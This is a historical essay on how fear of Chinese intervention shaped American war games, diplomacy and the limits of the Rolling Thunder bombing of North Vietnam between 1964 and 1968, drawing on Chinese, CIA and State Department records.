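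The American team bombed the North, and the North sent more troops south. By the end, the Americans had to either greatly expand the war against North Vietnam, which the players thought might bring China in on the scale of its intervention in Korea, or back down and lose prestige. The possibility that China would enter the war was enough to make further escalation look dangerous just when limited bombing had failed.

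The second game, SIGMA II-64, ran from 8 to 17 September with far more senior players, including McGeorge Bundy, General Earle Wheeler, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. China no longer had its own team, but Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, represented Chinese aims on the communist side. In the opening scenario, Chinese "volunteer" pilots were already flying for North Vietnam. In the first round, China moved a division into North Vietnam and put three more on alert. American aircraft destroyed every target on the game's list but did not stop the infiltration of the South. By the last day, the American team was planning landings in North Vietnam, faced a Chinese division in northern Laos and had turned to bombing China. Its members could not agree on whether to use nuclear weapons there.

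The games have since gained a reputation for predicting the war. In SIGMA II the game's president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, ten days before Johnson did. The match is less remarkable than it looks, because the players were working from existing contingency plans, and accounts differ over whether a player chose the date or the designers wrote it into the scenario. The game was wrong about China. The United States bombed North Vietnam for years without bombing China or fighting a Chinese division.

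The games also could not measure how likely China was to intervene, because Americans played the Chinese and their moves show only what American officials expected of Mao. In SIGMA II, the umpires also stopped Chinese troops from joining the fighting on the first day and denied the American team nuclear weapons, which removed the two events that mattered most. The games were better evidence about the American side, where some of the real decision-makers played roles close to their own. In three rounds, men who wanted a limited war reached the point of bombing China, escalating each time the previous step failed.

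LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they emphasized human emotions at the expense of calculating damage. These objections have some merit, because umpires who already doubted bombing could have made it fail. But Schneider and Ganz point out that the results stayed much the same even when the scenarios, rules and players changed, and Robert Johnson's group had reached a similar view without a game. Ball asked Rusk why Washington was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective, and apparently got no answer. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results reached the president.

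### China's warnings before the bombing

Beijing had been commenting on the American role in Vietnam since 1961, mostly without committing itself to anything. The CIA study of June 1965 on Chinese and North Vietnamese warnings traces the changes in wording. In June 1961 Zhou Enlai said that China could not be "indifferent" to events in the South. That November the Chinese reportedly told India that they reserved the right to take "direct action" for their own security. In December Marshal Lin Biao, the defence minister, promised Hanoi joint efforts to defend "our separate countries", which left open whether Chinese soldiers would fight in Vietnam. The United States still set up a military command in Saigon two months later.

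In the study, Arthur Cohen measured a threat by how precisely it committed a country to military action and how little room it left to back down. He gave no weight to strong adjectives or comparisons with earlier wars. By that standard China was holding back, sometimes more than Hanoi liked. In January 1964 a North Vietnamese party journal wrote that the United States would have to cope with China as well as North Vietnam if it invaded. The Chinese left that passage out when they reprinted the article.

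The warnings grew stronger in the summer. In late June Chinese officials led the Laotian ambassador to believe that China would act as it had in Korea if the United States put a division of Marines into Laos. On 6 July Chen Yi wrote that China and North Vietnam were as close as lips and teeth, and that the Chinese could not look on with folded arms in the face of "any aggression" against the North. By the end of the month Beijing had dropped the word "any". Cohen thought the Chinese had come to see it as dangerous because it covered air strikes too. Chen then told an Austrian journalist that China would intervene if the Americans carried the war to the North, which Cohen took to mean a ground attack. No Chinese leader had named such a condition in public before.

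In Cohen's account, China had two conflicting aims. It wanted to discourage air strikes on North Vietnam without leading Washington to conclude that the PLA was about to intervene and to bomb China preemptively. Vague language served the second aim at the expense of the first. Ellsberg's work on uncertain odds suggests that vagueness can itself deter, and American planning in 1964 supports this to some extent, but China's vagueness did not prevent the first air strike.

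Cohen worked mainly from published statements and wrote after the bombing had begun, so he could easily see the gap between Beijing's words and its commitments. The gap had been less obvious in Hanoi, where, according to a defector, party members had heard in late 1963 that the strength of the communist countries deterred the Americans from attacking.

### The Tonkin Gulf and the Chinese bomb

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack, which almost certainly never happened. American carrier aircraft then bombed military targets along a hundred miles of the North Vietnamese coast. John McCone, the director of the CIA, told Johnson that the North Vietnamese were reacting to covert raids on their islands and had not decided on a major escalation. Congress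 passed a resolution that gave Johnson wide authority to use force.

The strikes seem to have surprised Beijing, which waited a day before responding. It then declared that aggression against North Vietnam was aggression against China, and that China would not fail to lend "a helping hand". But the statement gave only North Vietnam the right to fight, and other countries just the right to assist. Vice Premier Li Xiannian privately pointed out China's patience and moderation to a Pakistani official. That autumn, a North Vietnamese official complained to a Westerner that the Soviets had done nothing and the Chinese had only talked.

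China put its forces in the south on alert and moved fighter units to airfields near the Vietnamese border. About three dozen MiG fighters also flew from China to Phuc Yen, an airfield outside Hanoi, giving North Vietnam its first combat air force. The May estimate had foreseen moves of this kind. They strengthened the North's defences and made war with China more plausible, since an American campaign would now have to deal with fighters that could retreat to Chinese bases.

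American officials nevertheless moved closer to bombing, and fear of China affected how they would bomb more than when they would start. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2b* describes an early consensus in favour of bombing that autumn. It attributes the delay to the coming presidential election, the instability of the Saigon government and the need for more proof of infiltration from the North, but not to China. *Draft of Plan of Action for South Vietnam*, a plan for provoking and pressing Hanoi from October onwards, is likewise concerned with avoiding military action that would be hard to justify to the American public, not with Chinese intervention.

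China's approaching nuclear test raised the opposite possibility, that the United States might attack China first. In 1963 Kennedy wanted to know whether the Soviet Union would help stop the Chinese programme, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, who had just finished the bombing study, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of destroying the facilities. On 15 September, during SIGMA II, Rusk, McNamara, McCone and McGeorge Bundy decided that they would rather let China test than attack without provocation. But if the two countries began fighting for some other reason, they would consider very seriously whether to strike the nuclear sites.

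The test of 16 October did not give China a weapon it could use against American cities, so at first it did little to increase the direct danger of a war to the United States. Over a longer period it made war with China a worse prospect. The September decision meanwhile gave Beijing a reason for caution, because any clash over Vietnam would give Washington an occasion to destroy China's nuclear programme. Chinese leaders could guess at this even if they never saw the decision.

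### The three options of November 1964

On 1 November, two days before the election, the Viet Cong shelled the American airfield at Bien Hoa near Saigon, killing four Americans and destroying five bombers. The Joint Chiefs asked for immediate air strikes, including on the North. Johnson refused and set up a working group under William Bundy to study the options. The CIA's history stresses that the group was asked to recommend how the United States should expand its part in the war, not whether it should.

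Bundy presented three options at a White House meeting later that month, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House*. Under Option A, the United States would go on as before and add reprisals for any further attack like Bien Hoa. Option B was a "hard/fast squeeze", a systematic bombing programme in which negotiations were not the immediate goal. Option C was a slow, controlled squeeze meant to bring about negotiations. Bundy warned that Option C was complicated and would need tight control.

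The range of options had narrowed. Bundy's October paper had included two courses that sought or tolerated negotiations without new military pressure. On 5 November William Colby, who ran the CIA's operations in the Far East, sent him another such idea, a conference on the Laotian model that might avert a confrontation with China. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c* records that the working group set aside massive intervention, essentially the Joint Chiefs' first recommendation, because it looked too risky and too expensive.

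Option C rested on the theory of graduated pressure, which held that Hanoi had a reason to make concessions only while it still had something to lose, such as a factory that had not been bombed. Each strike would therefore matter less for what it destroyed than for the further damage it led Hanoi to expect. Between strikes, the United States could wait for a response and then continue, speed up or stop. A sudden campaign against everything valuable would leave the United States with nothing more to threaten, and might persuade Hanoi that Washington wanted to destroy the regime no matter what Hanoi did.

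The slow squeeze also seemed less likely to bring China in, because it could begin in the southern part of North Vietnam, hundreds of miles from the Chinese border. In early February 1965, McCone proposed one raid a day, moving steadily northward, because he thought this less likely to provoke major Chinese intervention than the deep strikes the Joint Chiefs preferred. A fast campaign would also have to hit the MiGs at Phuc Yen early, which could draw in Chinese fighters before anyone had time to think.

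Going slowly does not in itself, however, reduce the danger. If China would fight once the bombing reached a certain line, a campaign that reached that line in six months would bring China into the war just as surely as one that reached it in six days. The slow approach is safer only if China gives a clear warning short of war and Washington recognises it and is willing to stop. The first Chinese attack in Korea had arguably been such a warning, and MacArthur had kept advancing.

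The Joint Chiefs worried less about China than about delay. They wanted a short, heavy campaign, and LeMay proposed sixteen days of attacks on more than ninety targets. They argued that small strikes would give Hanoi time to disperse its supplies, build air defences and get used to being bombed, and would let China increase its help gradually. In April 1965 McCone came to agree with them on one point, warning Johnson that limited bombing showed Hanoi how much the United States feared a wider war. In early 1966 the Joint Chiefs were still telling McNamara that any confrontation with China was more likely to develop gradually than to result from expanded American action.

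Neither side could convincingly answer the intelligence officers in Bundy's group, who thought that bombing would probably fail at any pace. North Vietnam's villages were largely self-sufficient, and its leaders had already accepted some risk of damage when they went to war. Bundy privately asked two members of the group whether a strong communist response might force a choice between defeat on the ground and using tactical nuclear weapons, which he thought would be catastrophic. The group did not pursue the question. When Johnson met his advisers on 19 November, Rusk, McNamara and Bundy did not mention the intelligence officers' doubts.

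In early December Johnson approved about a month of limited measures, including air strikes on infiltration routes in Laos, and accepted gradual bombing of the North as a possible second phase. The Viet Cong bombed an American officers' hotel in Saigon on Christmas Eve, and he again refused to retaliate. On 30 December he cabled Maxwell Taylor, now his ambassador in South Vietnam, that he had never felt the war would be won from the air. He wrote that it needed more Americans on the ground and that he was ready to send them.

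## How Beijing and Washington signalled their limits in 1965

### Mao's interview and the first air raids

On 9 January 1965, ten days after Johnson told Taylor he was ready to send more troops, Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the Vietnamese could cope with their own situation and that China would fight only if the United States attacked China. Qiang Zhai, who used newly available Chinese sources for an article in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, adds that Mao did not expect the war to spread to North Vietnam, because Rusk had said it would not. On 11 January, China's Central Military Commission ordered its forces to hold their fire when American aircraft entered Chinese airspace.

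Anyone in Washington who took Mao at his word could conclude that bombing North Vietnam would not bring China into the war. Four weeks after he spoke, the United States began air raids in retaliation for the attack on Pleiku.

On 13 February Beijing asked whether the Americans wanted to repeat the lesson of Korea in Indochina. At about the same time, its foreign ministry arranged for an Agence France-Presse correspondent to visit the border with Vietnam. An official in Kunming told him the visit was meant to show that China was not preparing to intervene, and the correspondent told American officials that he had seen no military activity. Arthur Cohen, who studied the Chinese warnings for the CIA, thought Beijing wanted to head off an American strike on its southern bases. China had already worried about such a strike in 1964, but the bombing of North Vietnam made the worry more pressing.

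China's offer of volunteers in March followed the same pattern. On 25 March the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that China was ready to send men to fight in South Vietnam whenever the South Vietnamese people wanted them. No Chinese pledge had gone so far before. But the National Liberation Front, the political organisation of the southern communists, had so far asked only for weapons and supplies, so the pledge did not yet commit China to anything. On the same day, apparently on official guidance, a Japanese correspondent in Beijing reported that the time was not ripe for sending troops, and that China would use the PLA only if it feared that American ground forces would sweep through all of Vietnam, including the North.

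Beijing spoke more boldly about what North Vietnam could do than about what China itself would do. On 13 February it stated that North Vietnam had won the right to take the initiative against the South, which Cohen read as a call to send the North Vietnamese army across the 17th parallel in force. North Vietnam's news agency left the passage out of its summary, but in June, when the *People's Daily* wrote that the parallel no longer existed as a military line, Hanoi broadcast the full article.

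In late March, Zhou Enlai told the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu that the war could go through four stages, according to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversations Between the Romanian Delegation Led by First Secretary* (1965). The first was already under way, with the Americans fighting in the South and bombing part of the North. Next they might bomb all of North Vietnam, including Hanoi, and blockade its coast. Zhou said this would certainly draw China in, with volunteers as well as weapons if Hanoi asked for them. After that the United States might bomb Chinese air bases, and China would have to resist. The worst possibility was an all-out invasion of China, which he thought few people in the American government wanted.

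Zhou had decided not to share his thinking with the Soviet leader Anastas Mikoyan, for fear that Mikoyan would repeat it, so he probably did not mean these remarks for Washington. That makes them a useful check on the messages he did send there. The remarks suggest that he had not settled on a ground invasion as the only event that would bring China into the war. He also expected only two American divisions and one division of allied troops in South Vietnam, a much smaller war than the one that came.

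Zhou had noticed that the bombing moved north, paused and moved back. He told Ceaușescu that the Americans took a step and then waited to see what happened because they were afraid and lacked a longer-term plan. Zhou took the pauses of graduated pressure as indecision, and McCone would soon warn Johnson that the communists would interpret them this way.

### Zhou's message to Ayub Khan

On 2 April Zhou met President Ayub Khan of Pakistan in Karachi. Ayub was about to visit Moscow and was then due in Washington. Pakistan was an American ally on good terms with China, so Ayub could expect a better hearing than Panikkar, the Indian ambassador who had carried Zhou's warning in 1950. According to the Wilson Center's *Excerpt from a Conversation between Zhou Enlai and Pakistani President Ayub Khan* (1965), Zhou drew the comparison himself, saying that the Americans might disbelieve China again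 or might believe it this time, but that the friend carrying the message was now Pakistan instead of India.

Zhou told Ayub that China would help whenever North Vietnam or the National Liberation Front asked, and that the United States was wrong to think, as it seemed to, that China would not support Vietnam as long as the war did not reach China. He said that war spread like fire and nobody could draw a line to stop it. Ayub answered that Washington had little doubt that China would send troops if the pressure on Vietnam continued, but doubted that the Soviet Union would help. Zhou told him to ask the Soviets. He said that China was not counting on them, and that an American army that entered China would be in serious trouble even if they stayed out.

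Zhou asked Ayub to pass on a short message in Washington. Three versions of it survive: the record of their talk, the account Zhou gave two National Liberation Front envoys on 16 May, and a later published text, which Zhai quotes.

| Point | Record of 2 April | Zhou's account of 16 May | Later published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's intentions | China will not start a war with the United States | The same | The same |
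| China's word | China means what it says and will honour its international obligations | China's deeds match its words, and it will go to Vietnam if needed, as it went to Korea | China will support any country that the United States attacks, and will fight to the end if this leads to an attack on China |
| China's readiness | China is prepared | All of China is ready, including the provinces next to Vietnam | China is prepared, and American forces that enter it will not get out, even if they use nuclear weapons |
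| If the war reaches China | Not listed as a point | The war will have no limits, and China can answer an air war with a ground war | Bombing means war, war has no boundaries, and China will answer bombing on the ground |

The Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and Muhammad Ayub Khan* (1965), the Chinese text from a collection of Zhou's diplomatic papers published in 1990, has the same three points, so the translation does not explain the difference between three points and four. Zhou had also warned of a war without limits before May. He told Ayub that if the United States bombed China, the Chinese might act "everywhere on the ground", but he left this out when he summed up. A messenger who took only the summary to Washington would have omitted the most useful part of the warning, that the Americans could not confine a war with China to the air.

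Zhou's point about China keeping its word varied with the audience. He did not tell Ayub what China's obligations were. The published text refers to "support and assistance", which could mean weapons alone. Only the version he gave the Vietnamese envoys, recorded in the Wilson Center's *Discussion between Zhou Enlai, Nguyen Van Hieu and Nguyen Thi Binh* (1965), has China going to Vietnam as it had gone to Korea. Zhou had the most reason to make the message sound firm when describing it to the envoys, who had the most reason to want such a promise.

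None of the three versions mentions the 17th parallel, but Zhou raised that threshold with other leaders. On 3 and 4 April he told Ne Win, Burma's ruler, that an American ground attack on North Vietnam would be sufficient reason for the PLA to intervene. In mid-April he told Prince Norodom Sihanouk, Cambodia's head of state, that China would send no troops to North Vietnam unless American or South Vietnamese troops invaded it. This was misleading, because that same month China signed agreements with Hanoi to send support troops, who began to arrive in June without any invasion. Zhou may have meant only combat troops.

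Johnson then postponed Ayub's visit, so Ayub could not deliver Zhou's message as planned. Zhai calls the message China's most serious warning to the United States and infers from Johnson's caution in Rolling Thunder that Washington did not overlook it. But Johnson had been cautious from the start of the campaign, a month before Zhou spoke to Ayub. Cohen's study, finished on 9 June, is better evidence that American intelligence learned of the threshold Zhou had given elsewhere, because it reports the conversations with both Ne Win and Sihanouk.

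### Chen Yi and the British chargé

On 31 May, China tried sending its message through another American ally, Britain. When Donald Hopson, the British chargé d'affaires in Beijing, made his first call on Foreign Minister Chen Yi, Chen repeated the message that Zhou had given Ayub and talked at length about Vietnam. The British passed his words on to Washington.

A few days later, William Bundy gave Rusk his reading of the message in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Bundy)*. He had no doubt that Chen had meant it for the United States. He found Chen tough about North Vietnam's resolve and about China "going all the way" if it entered the war, but mild about when it would enter, since Chen seemed to be saying that China would stay out unless it was itself attacked. The substance was not new to Bundy, who was more struck by how forthcoming Chen had been.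 He concluded that Beijing wanted a channel to Washington and had perhaps chosen this one for the time being.

Bundy also wrote that the message had allegedly gone through Ayub once before but had not been "clearly conveyed to us through that channel". Some version may therefore have reached Washington from Pakistan, but not in a form the State Department could recognise as a formal warning. This time Bundy made sure China would know its message had arrived by telling the British they could inform Chen that the Americans had received it. Hopson was due to see Chen again soon.

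If Bundy read Chen correctly, an invasion of North Vietnam would not necessarily have brought China into the war, which contradicts what Zhou had told Ne Win. Chen may have left out the 17th parallel because China had already mentioned it so often. He may also have wanted to calm Washington just before Chinese troops entered North Vietnam, when an American attack on China would have been especially unwelcome. An American official who had only the Hopson message would have understood China's limit differently from one who had only the reports from Rangoon.

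The title of the main study of these exchanges, *Informing the Enemy* (Hershberg and Chen 2005), describes what Zhou and Chen Yi were doing. To deter an attack without provoking one, a government has to tell its enemy both what it will tolerate and what it will not. China had usually been clearer about one than the other, but in the Hopson conversation it tried to convey both.

### The threats that China made most clearly

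Cohen judged the warnings of 1965, like those of 1964, by how precisely they committed China to act and how little room they left it to back down. He added that a vague threat can still be strong if the country making it is visibly moving forces into position.

By this test, China's response to the bombing of North Vietnam was very weak. On 2 March a Chinese official told a Japanese correspondent that China would take "real action" if the United States bombed on a larger scale. Asked whether that meant bombing Hanoi, the official would say only that preparations were complete. In a statement on 12 March, the Chinese government told the Americans that they could act in their way and China would act in its own. It played down the Marines who had just landed at Da Nang, asking how 3,500 men could save the Americans from defeat. Cohen thought this taunt had a practical purpose, because China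 had no need to respond to the Marines if they made no difference.

China was clearest about how it would respond to a major American ground attack on North Vietnam or on China itself, which Cohen thought the least likely development. He inferred that China would definitely intervene on the ground if large American ground forces crossed the 17th parallel and the North Vietnamese could not cope and asked for Chinese help. Cohen could not tell whether the PLA would enter Vietnam if the Americans bombed bases in China but kept their troops out of the North.

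Cohen took China's clarity about a ground invasion, the least likely event, as a sign of weakness, since a government can safely make bold threats about something it does not expect to happen. But an invasion was unlikely partly because Washington already feared that it would bring China in. A successful threat prevents the event it warns against, so the pattern Cohen found would look much the same whether China was bluffing or had deterred an invasion.

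His uncertainty about an attack on China came partly from the public record. On 10 May Luo Ruiqing, the PLA's chief of staff, wrote that China would not attack unless attacked but would "certainly counterattack" if it was. He did not say whether a counterattack meant Chinese aircraft or Chinese armies. Zhou was more exact in the private message he gave Ayub, which said that China would respond to an air attack by fighting on the ground.

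Some of Beijing's retellings of the Korean War made its threat to intervene less precise. In April Snow wrote in a Japanese magazine that the Chinese had sent volunteers to Korea only after bombs began to fall on transport links across the Yalu. If this was how Chinese leaders now described 1950, they were implying that China had fought because its own territory was under attack. Cohen doubted that they meant to imply this, because they were saying something different in other interviews. But he concluded at least that China did not consider air strikes on North Vietnam sufficient reason to intervene.

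### The secret agreements with Hanoi

China had made its most definite commitments in private. A Chinese source cited by Zhai describes an agreement in 1963 under which China would send combat troops into North Vietnam if American soldiers crossed the 17th parallel. These troops would fight in the North, freeing North Vietnamese troops to march south. The agreement's exact date and terms remain unclear. Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, visited Hanoi in mid-1963 and told Ho Chi Minh that in a war he could regard China as his rear area.

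In April 1965 Le Duan, the head of the North Vietnamese party, and Vo Nguyen Giap, the defence minister, went to Beijing to ask for more help, in the form of volunteer pilots, soldiers and engineers. They hoped that Chinese pilots would keep American bombing south of the 20th or even the 19th parallel, defend Hanoi, protect the main transport routes and raise morale. Liu Shaoqi promised to send whatever part of China's forces they requested and left the initiative to them. In May Ho Chi Minh asked Mao for help with twelve roads north of Hanoi, and Mao agreed.

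In early June Luo Ruiqing and Van Tien Dung, his North Vietnamese counterpart, worked out what China would do in three cases. If the war stayed as it was, North Vietnam would fight on its own, and China would give it whatever support it needed. If the American navy and air force supported a South Vietnamese attack on the North, China would send its own navy and air force. If American ground troops attacked the North, Chinese ground troops would act as a strategic reserve and fight whenever necessary, either strengthening the North's defences for a counter-offensive or launching an attack of their own.

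Luo and Dung's agreement closely matched what Cohen was inferring in Washington at about the same time from newspapers and diplomatic reports. His study linked a definite Chinese response only to large American ground forces, however, while the agreement also covered a South Vietnamese invasion. In 1950 American officials had believed that South Korean troops could safely cross a line that American troops could not. Under the agreement with Hanoi, South Vietnamese troops would have no such safety if American ships or aircraft took part. Zhou had hinted at this when he named South Vietnamese troops to Sihanouk.

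The agreement itself could not deter the United States, which did not know its terms. It matters to the later argument because it shows that China had military plans behind its warnings about the 17th parallel, so Zhou did not invent the threat he conveyed to Ne Win. But the plans do not prove that Mao would have carried them out, and Chinese leaders soon went back on a commitment to Hanoi.

Luo and Dung had also discussed how Chinese pilots might fight. They could fly North Vietnamese aircraft, bring their own to bases in North Vietnam, or fly from China and land in Vietnam only to refuel. The two generals called the last option the Andong model, after Chinese air operations in the Korean War. On 16 July 1965 the Chinese General Staff told Hanoi that the time was "not appropriate" for sending pilots. The date and the phrase come from a Vietnamese government paper of 1979, when the two countries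 were enemies and Hanoi had reason to make China look unreliable. But Zhai concludes from newer Chinese material that China never provided the pilots.

Zhai suggests that China withheld its pilots because its air force was too limited for the task and Beijing wanted to avoid a direct clash. If the pilots flew from Chinese airfields, American aircraft might follow them home, and American officials had been threatening such "hot pursuit" since March. Both the intelligence estimate of May 1964 and Humphrey's memorandum described how such a chase could lead to a ground war. Chinese leaders seem to have seen much the same danger and avoided the form of help most likely to provoke a chase. North Vietnam came to rely more on the Soviet Union for its air defence.

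### Troops in regular uniform

From June 1965 China sent anti-aircraft, railway, engineering, mine-sweeping and supply units into North Vietnam. Zhai counts more than 320,000 men in total between then and March 1973, though fewer were there at any one time. About 1,100 of them died and 4,200 were wounded before the last left in August 1973.

The men China sent to North Vietnam were support troops, but some of them manned anti-aircraft guns and fought American aircraft. Zhou Enlai had said in Bucharest that he expected China to send men only after the Americans bombed the whole of North Vietnam, and he had told Sihanouk that it would send none unless there was an invasion. China sent them earlier than either statement implied, but in a more limited role than Washington feared.

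Allen Whiting, an American specialist on Chinese foreign policy whom Zhai cites, noticed that China did little to hide its troops in North Vietnam. They wore regular uniforms, American aircraft could photograph them, and American listening posts could pick up their radio traffic. China also built a large base complex at Yen Bai, in the northwest of the country. Whiting and Zhai believe that Beijing wanted American intelligence to see all this, and that it deterred an invasion.

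In Korea in 1950, China hid its armies, which surprised MacArthur but gave him no reason to stop. Troops meant to prevent a war have to be visible before it starts. With Chinese troops in North Vietnam in 1965, an American army marching on Hanoi would probably have had to kill some of them, and Mao would then have found it much harder to stay out. In Cohen's terms, the deployment removed the room to back down that China's words had left. It was also the kind of visible military movement that he thought could make a vague threat strong.

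Some of this visibility may have been unavoidable, since tens of thousands of men repairing railways and building a base are hard to hide from aerial cameras, and China may have seen no point in trying. Beijing also had practical reasons for sending the men, who kept supplies moving and freed North Vietnamese troops for the South. Whatever Beijing's motives, American planners had to allow for a Chinese anti-aircraft division, even if they could dismiss a *People's Daily* editorial as propaganda.

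### American assurances and threats

The United States also sent signals through talks between the two countries' ambassadors in Warsaw, which Zhou said had gone on for ten years with no result. The Americans said there that they had no intention of fighting China, and they gave the British the same assurance. Zhou knew that Britain's foreign secretary had repeated it after visiting Washington, and that Prime Minister Harold Wilson had heard Johnson say the United States would not attack China.

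Zhou repeated these assurances accurately to Ayub and Ceaușescu, so he had clearly received them, but they did not comfort him. He told Ayub that Washington was trying to separate China from Vietnam, just as it was trying to separate North Vietnam from the South. He told Ceaușescu that Wilson might be reassured, but China could not delude itself and had to prepare for an attack.

American officials combined reassurance with threats. According to Zhou, they were warning that if Vietnam turned into another Korean War, they would no longer treat China as a shelter and would carry the war there. Together the two messages gave China a reason to keep out of the main fighting, since it could expect to be safe only if it did.

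By reassuring each other, Beijing and Washington made a larger war less likely, but they also made it safer to keep fighting the smaller one, in which the Vietnamese suffered most. Beijing could send railway troops and weapons to North Vietnam at less risk as long as it expected the Americans to avoid Chinese territory. Washington, expecting China to respond only to an invasion of the North or an attack on China itself, could go on bombing.

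### Was there a tacit understanding?

The academic study *Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* argues that China and the United States reached a tacit understanding to limit their involvement because each feared that the fighting in Indochina would spread into a war between them. According to the study, they reached it through subtle public signals and quite possibly through confidential messages. The Hopson channel supports the suggestion of confidential messages, since Chen Yi used it to send China's terms privately to Washington, and Washington let him know that they had arrived.

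The behaviour of the two sides is also consistent with an understanding between them. The United States did not invade North Vietnam or begin a bombing campaign against China. China did not send infantry to fight the Americans in the South, and it withheld its pilots. But both governments had troubles at home, and each could have held back for its own reasons without any agreement. Showing that they had an understanding would take evidence that each side knew the other's terms and relied on the other to keep to them.

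China said that it would not start a war with the United States, and the United States said that it would not attack China. China also told several intermediaries that it would enter the war if the United States invaded North Vietnam, but the American assurances that Zhou quoted did not rule out an invasion. Washington kept that option open, although it was deterred from using it.

Neither side relied very much on the other's word. In April, Mao cancelled the order to hold fire after American aircraft flew over the Chinese island of Hainan. That month he also told his generals to prepare for enemy paratroopers landing deep inside China. He was already moving much of the country's industry inland, in a programme called the Third Front. According to a General Staff report of April 1964, fourteen large cities held about 60 per cent of China's civilian machine-building industry and 52 per cent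 of its defence industry, all of it exposed to air attack. Mao approved the report on 12 August 1964, a week after the American raids that followed the Tonkin Gulf incident.

Liu Shaoqi told military planners in May 1965 that if China made excellent preparations, the enemy might not dare to invade. The Third Front was therefore partly a deterrent, but it was far too expensive to be only a signal. China's leaders would hardly have moved factories into the mountains, at the expense of an economy still recovering from famine, if they had trusted Johnson's assurances.

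In February 1966 the American consulate in Hong Kong, the main US post for watching China, studied a Communist Party campaign warning the Chinese population that the United States planned to attack. The State Department's *Telegram From the Consulate General at Hong Kong* (1966) reports that the consulate no longer saw the campaign as mainly a precaution. The diplomats now thought that China's leaders really expected major American operations against the mainland soon, perhaps with landings as well as air attacks, and that this belief could not be dismissed as irrational.

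Eight months after the Hopson message, with Chinese troops in North Vietnam and no American troops there, the consulate believed that Beijing still feared an attack that Washington had repeatedly said it would not make. Each government had learned roughly what the other might fight over, but neither trusted the other to stay within those limits. Walton thinks China would probably have intervened only in what it saw as self-defence. But because its leaders expected an attack, they might have taken an American move against North Vietnam as the first stage of a war against China and intervened on that basis.

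## How fear of China shaped the bombing, 1965–1968

Rolling Thunder began on 2 March 1965 with raids on two minor targets just north of the demilitarized zone, hundreds of miles from China's land border. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* (2005) recounts that officials in Washington had chosen the targets, the timing and other details. By the autumn of 1967, American aircraft were attacking railway bridges and yards close to the border. Fear of China helps explain why the bombing took two and a half years to move that far north, but several of the limits that slowed it had little to do with China.

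### Control from Washington

Commanders could not plan the campaign far ahead. According to the Pentagon Papers' *The Air War in North Vietnam*, Washington accepted bombing proposals only in weekly packages, and each package went through senior officials at the Defense Department, the State Department and the White House. Johnson settled some of the hardest cases at Tuesday lunches with his closest advisers. In *To Hanoi and Back*, an official Air Force history, Thompson (2000) writes that no earlier president had been so closely involved in choosing targets and tactics.

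Pilots had more freedom on armed reconnaissance, in which they attacked trucks, trains and other targets they came across, but Washington still decided what kinds of target they could hit, how many missions they could fly and how far north they could go. The northern limit moved in stages to the 19th parallel, the 20th, and by mid-1965 to 20°30′, still about thirty miles short of Hanoi. Over the same months, strikes on major targets rose from one or two a week to ten or twelve.

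The officials who chose gradual bombing accepted the generals' point that it would put less pressure on Hanoi than an all-out campaign. But they feared that all-out bombing might widen the war, do too much political damage, and lose a chance to succeed with less violence.

Hanoi had not given in by the summer of 1965, and officials began to justify the bombing, even among themselves, as a way to obstruct the flow of men and supplies to the South. This made restraint easier to defend, because the routes that mattered most directly to the fighting ran through the narrow southern part of North Vietnam, and officials could give military reasons for resisting demands to bomb Hanoi and Haiphong. In July, as Johnson prepared to send large ground forces, they also did not want the air attacks to look like preparation for an invasion of the North. China's clearest warnings concerned an invasion, so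 bombing that suggested one was coming could be dangerous even if no American soldier crossed the 17th parallel.

Rolling Thunder was a large campaign despite these limits. The *Rolling Thunder 53 Strike Map* (1967) on DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site, gives the campaign's totals as 643,000 tons of bombs dropped and about 52,000 Vietnamese civilians killed.

### The closed zones

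The limit most plainly linked to China was a buffer zone along the border, meant to keep American aircraft out of China. It reached 30 nautical miles, or about 55 kilometres, into North Vietnam. CIA's *The Rolling Thunder Attack*, a review of the campaign, describes the zone as "not acknowledged as a military requirement". A jet flying at 500 knots covers 30 nautical miles in less than four minutes, so a pilot who misread a map or chased an enemy fighter could be over China before anyone could call him back. The zone also gave North Vietnam a safe place to hold trains from China during the day, until they could move south at night or in bad weather.

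*Rolling Thunder Gains Momentum*, part of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history of the war, gives the sizes of the restricted zones around Hanoi and Haiphong. Each city had an outer zone, where airmen needed express permission to strike most targets, and an inner zone with still tighter rules. The outer zones reached 30 nautical miles from Hanoi and 10 from Haiphong, and the inner zones reached 10 and 4.

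The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts* attributes all these zones to the wish to keep Chinese and Soviet forces out of the war. That fits the border strip, but records of how the inner zones were created point to other motives. On 13 and 14 December 1966 American aircraft bombed targets in Hanoi, and communist governments reported heavy damage to civilian areas. The raids caused an international outcry and came just as contacts with Hanoi through Polish diplomats had seemed promising. In response, Johnson barred attacks inside the ten-mile circle unless he specifically approved them. In January 1968 he banned all strikes within five miles of the city's centre, apparently to help another diplomatic effort. When the Joint Chiefs asked for smaller zones a month later, Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon civilian, objected that more civilians would die.

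At Haiphong the main worry was hitting Soviet ships. On 29 June 1967 Navy pilots attacking a gun position in the port accidentally hit a Soviet vessel. Relations with Moscow were already strained over that month's Arab-Israeli war. Johnson demanded steps to prevent another incident, and on 30 June the Joint Chiefs drew the four-mile circle. In January 1968 an American aircraft dropping mines near the port narrowly missed a second Soviet ship, and Johnson widened the circle to five miles.

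The ban on mining the harbour itself, which lasted until 1972, also had more to do with the Soviet Union than with China. In February 1967 the American ambassador to the Soviet Union warned that the Soviets would react extremely badly to mining. In May the CIA opposed mining as too provocative to the Soviets, and McNamara and his deputy, Cyrus Vance, argued against it because of "the confrontation this might cause with the Soviet Union". According to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, officials also worried about hitting Chinese ships.

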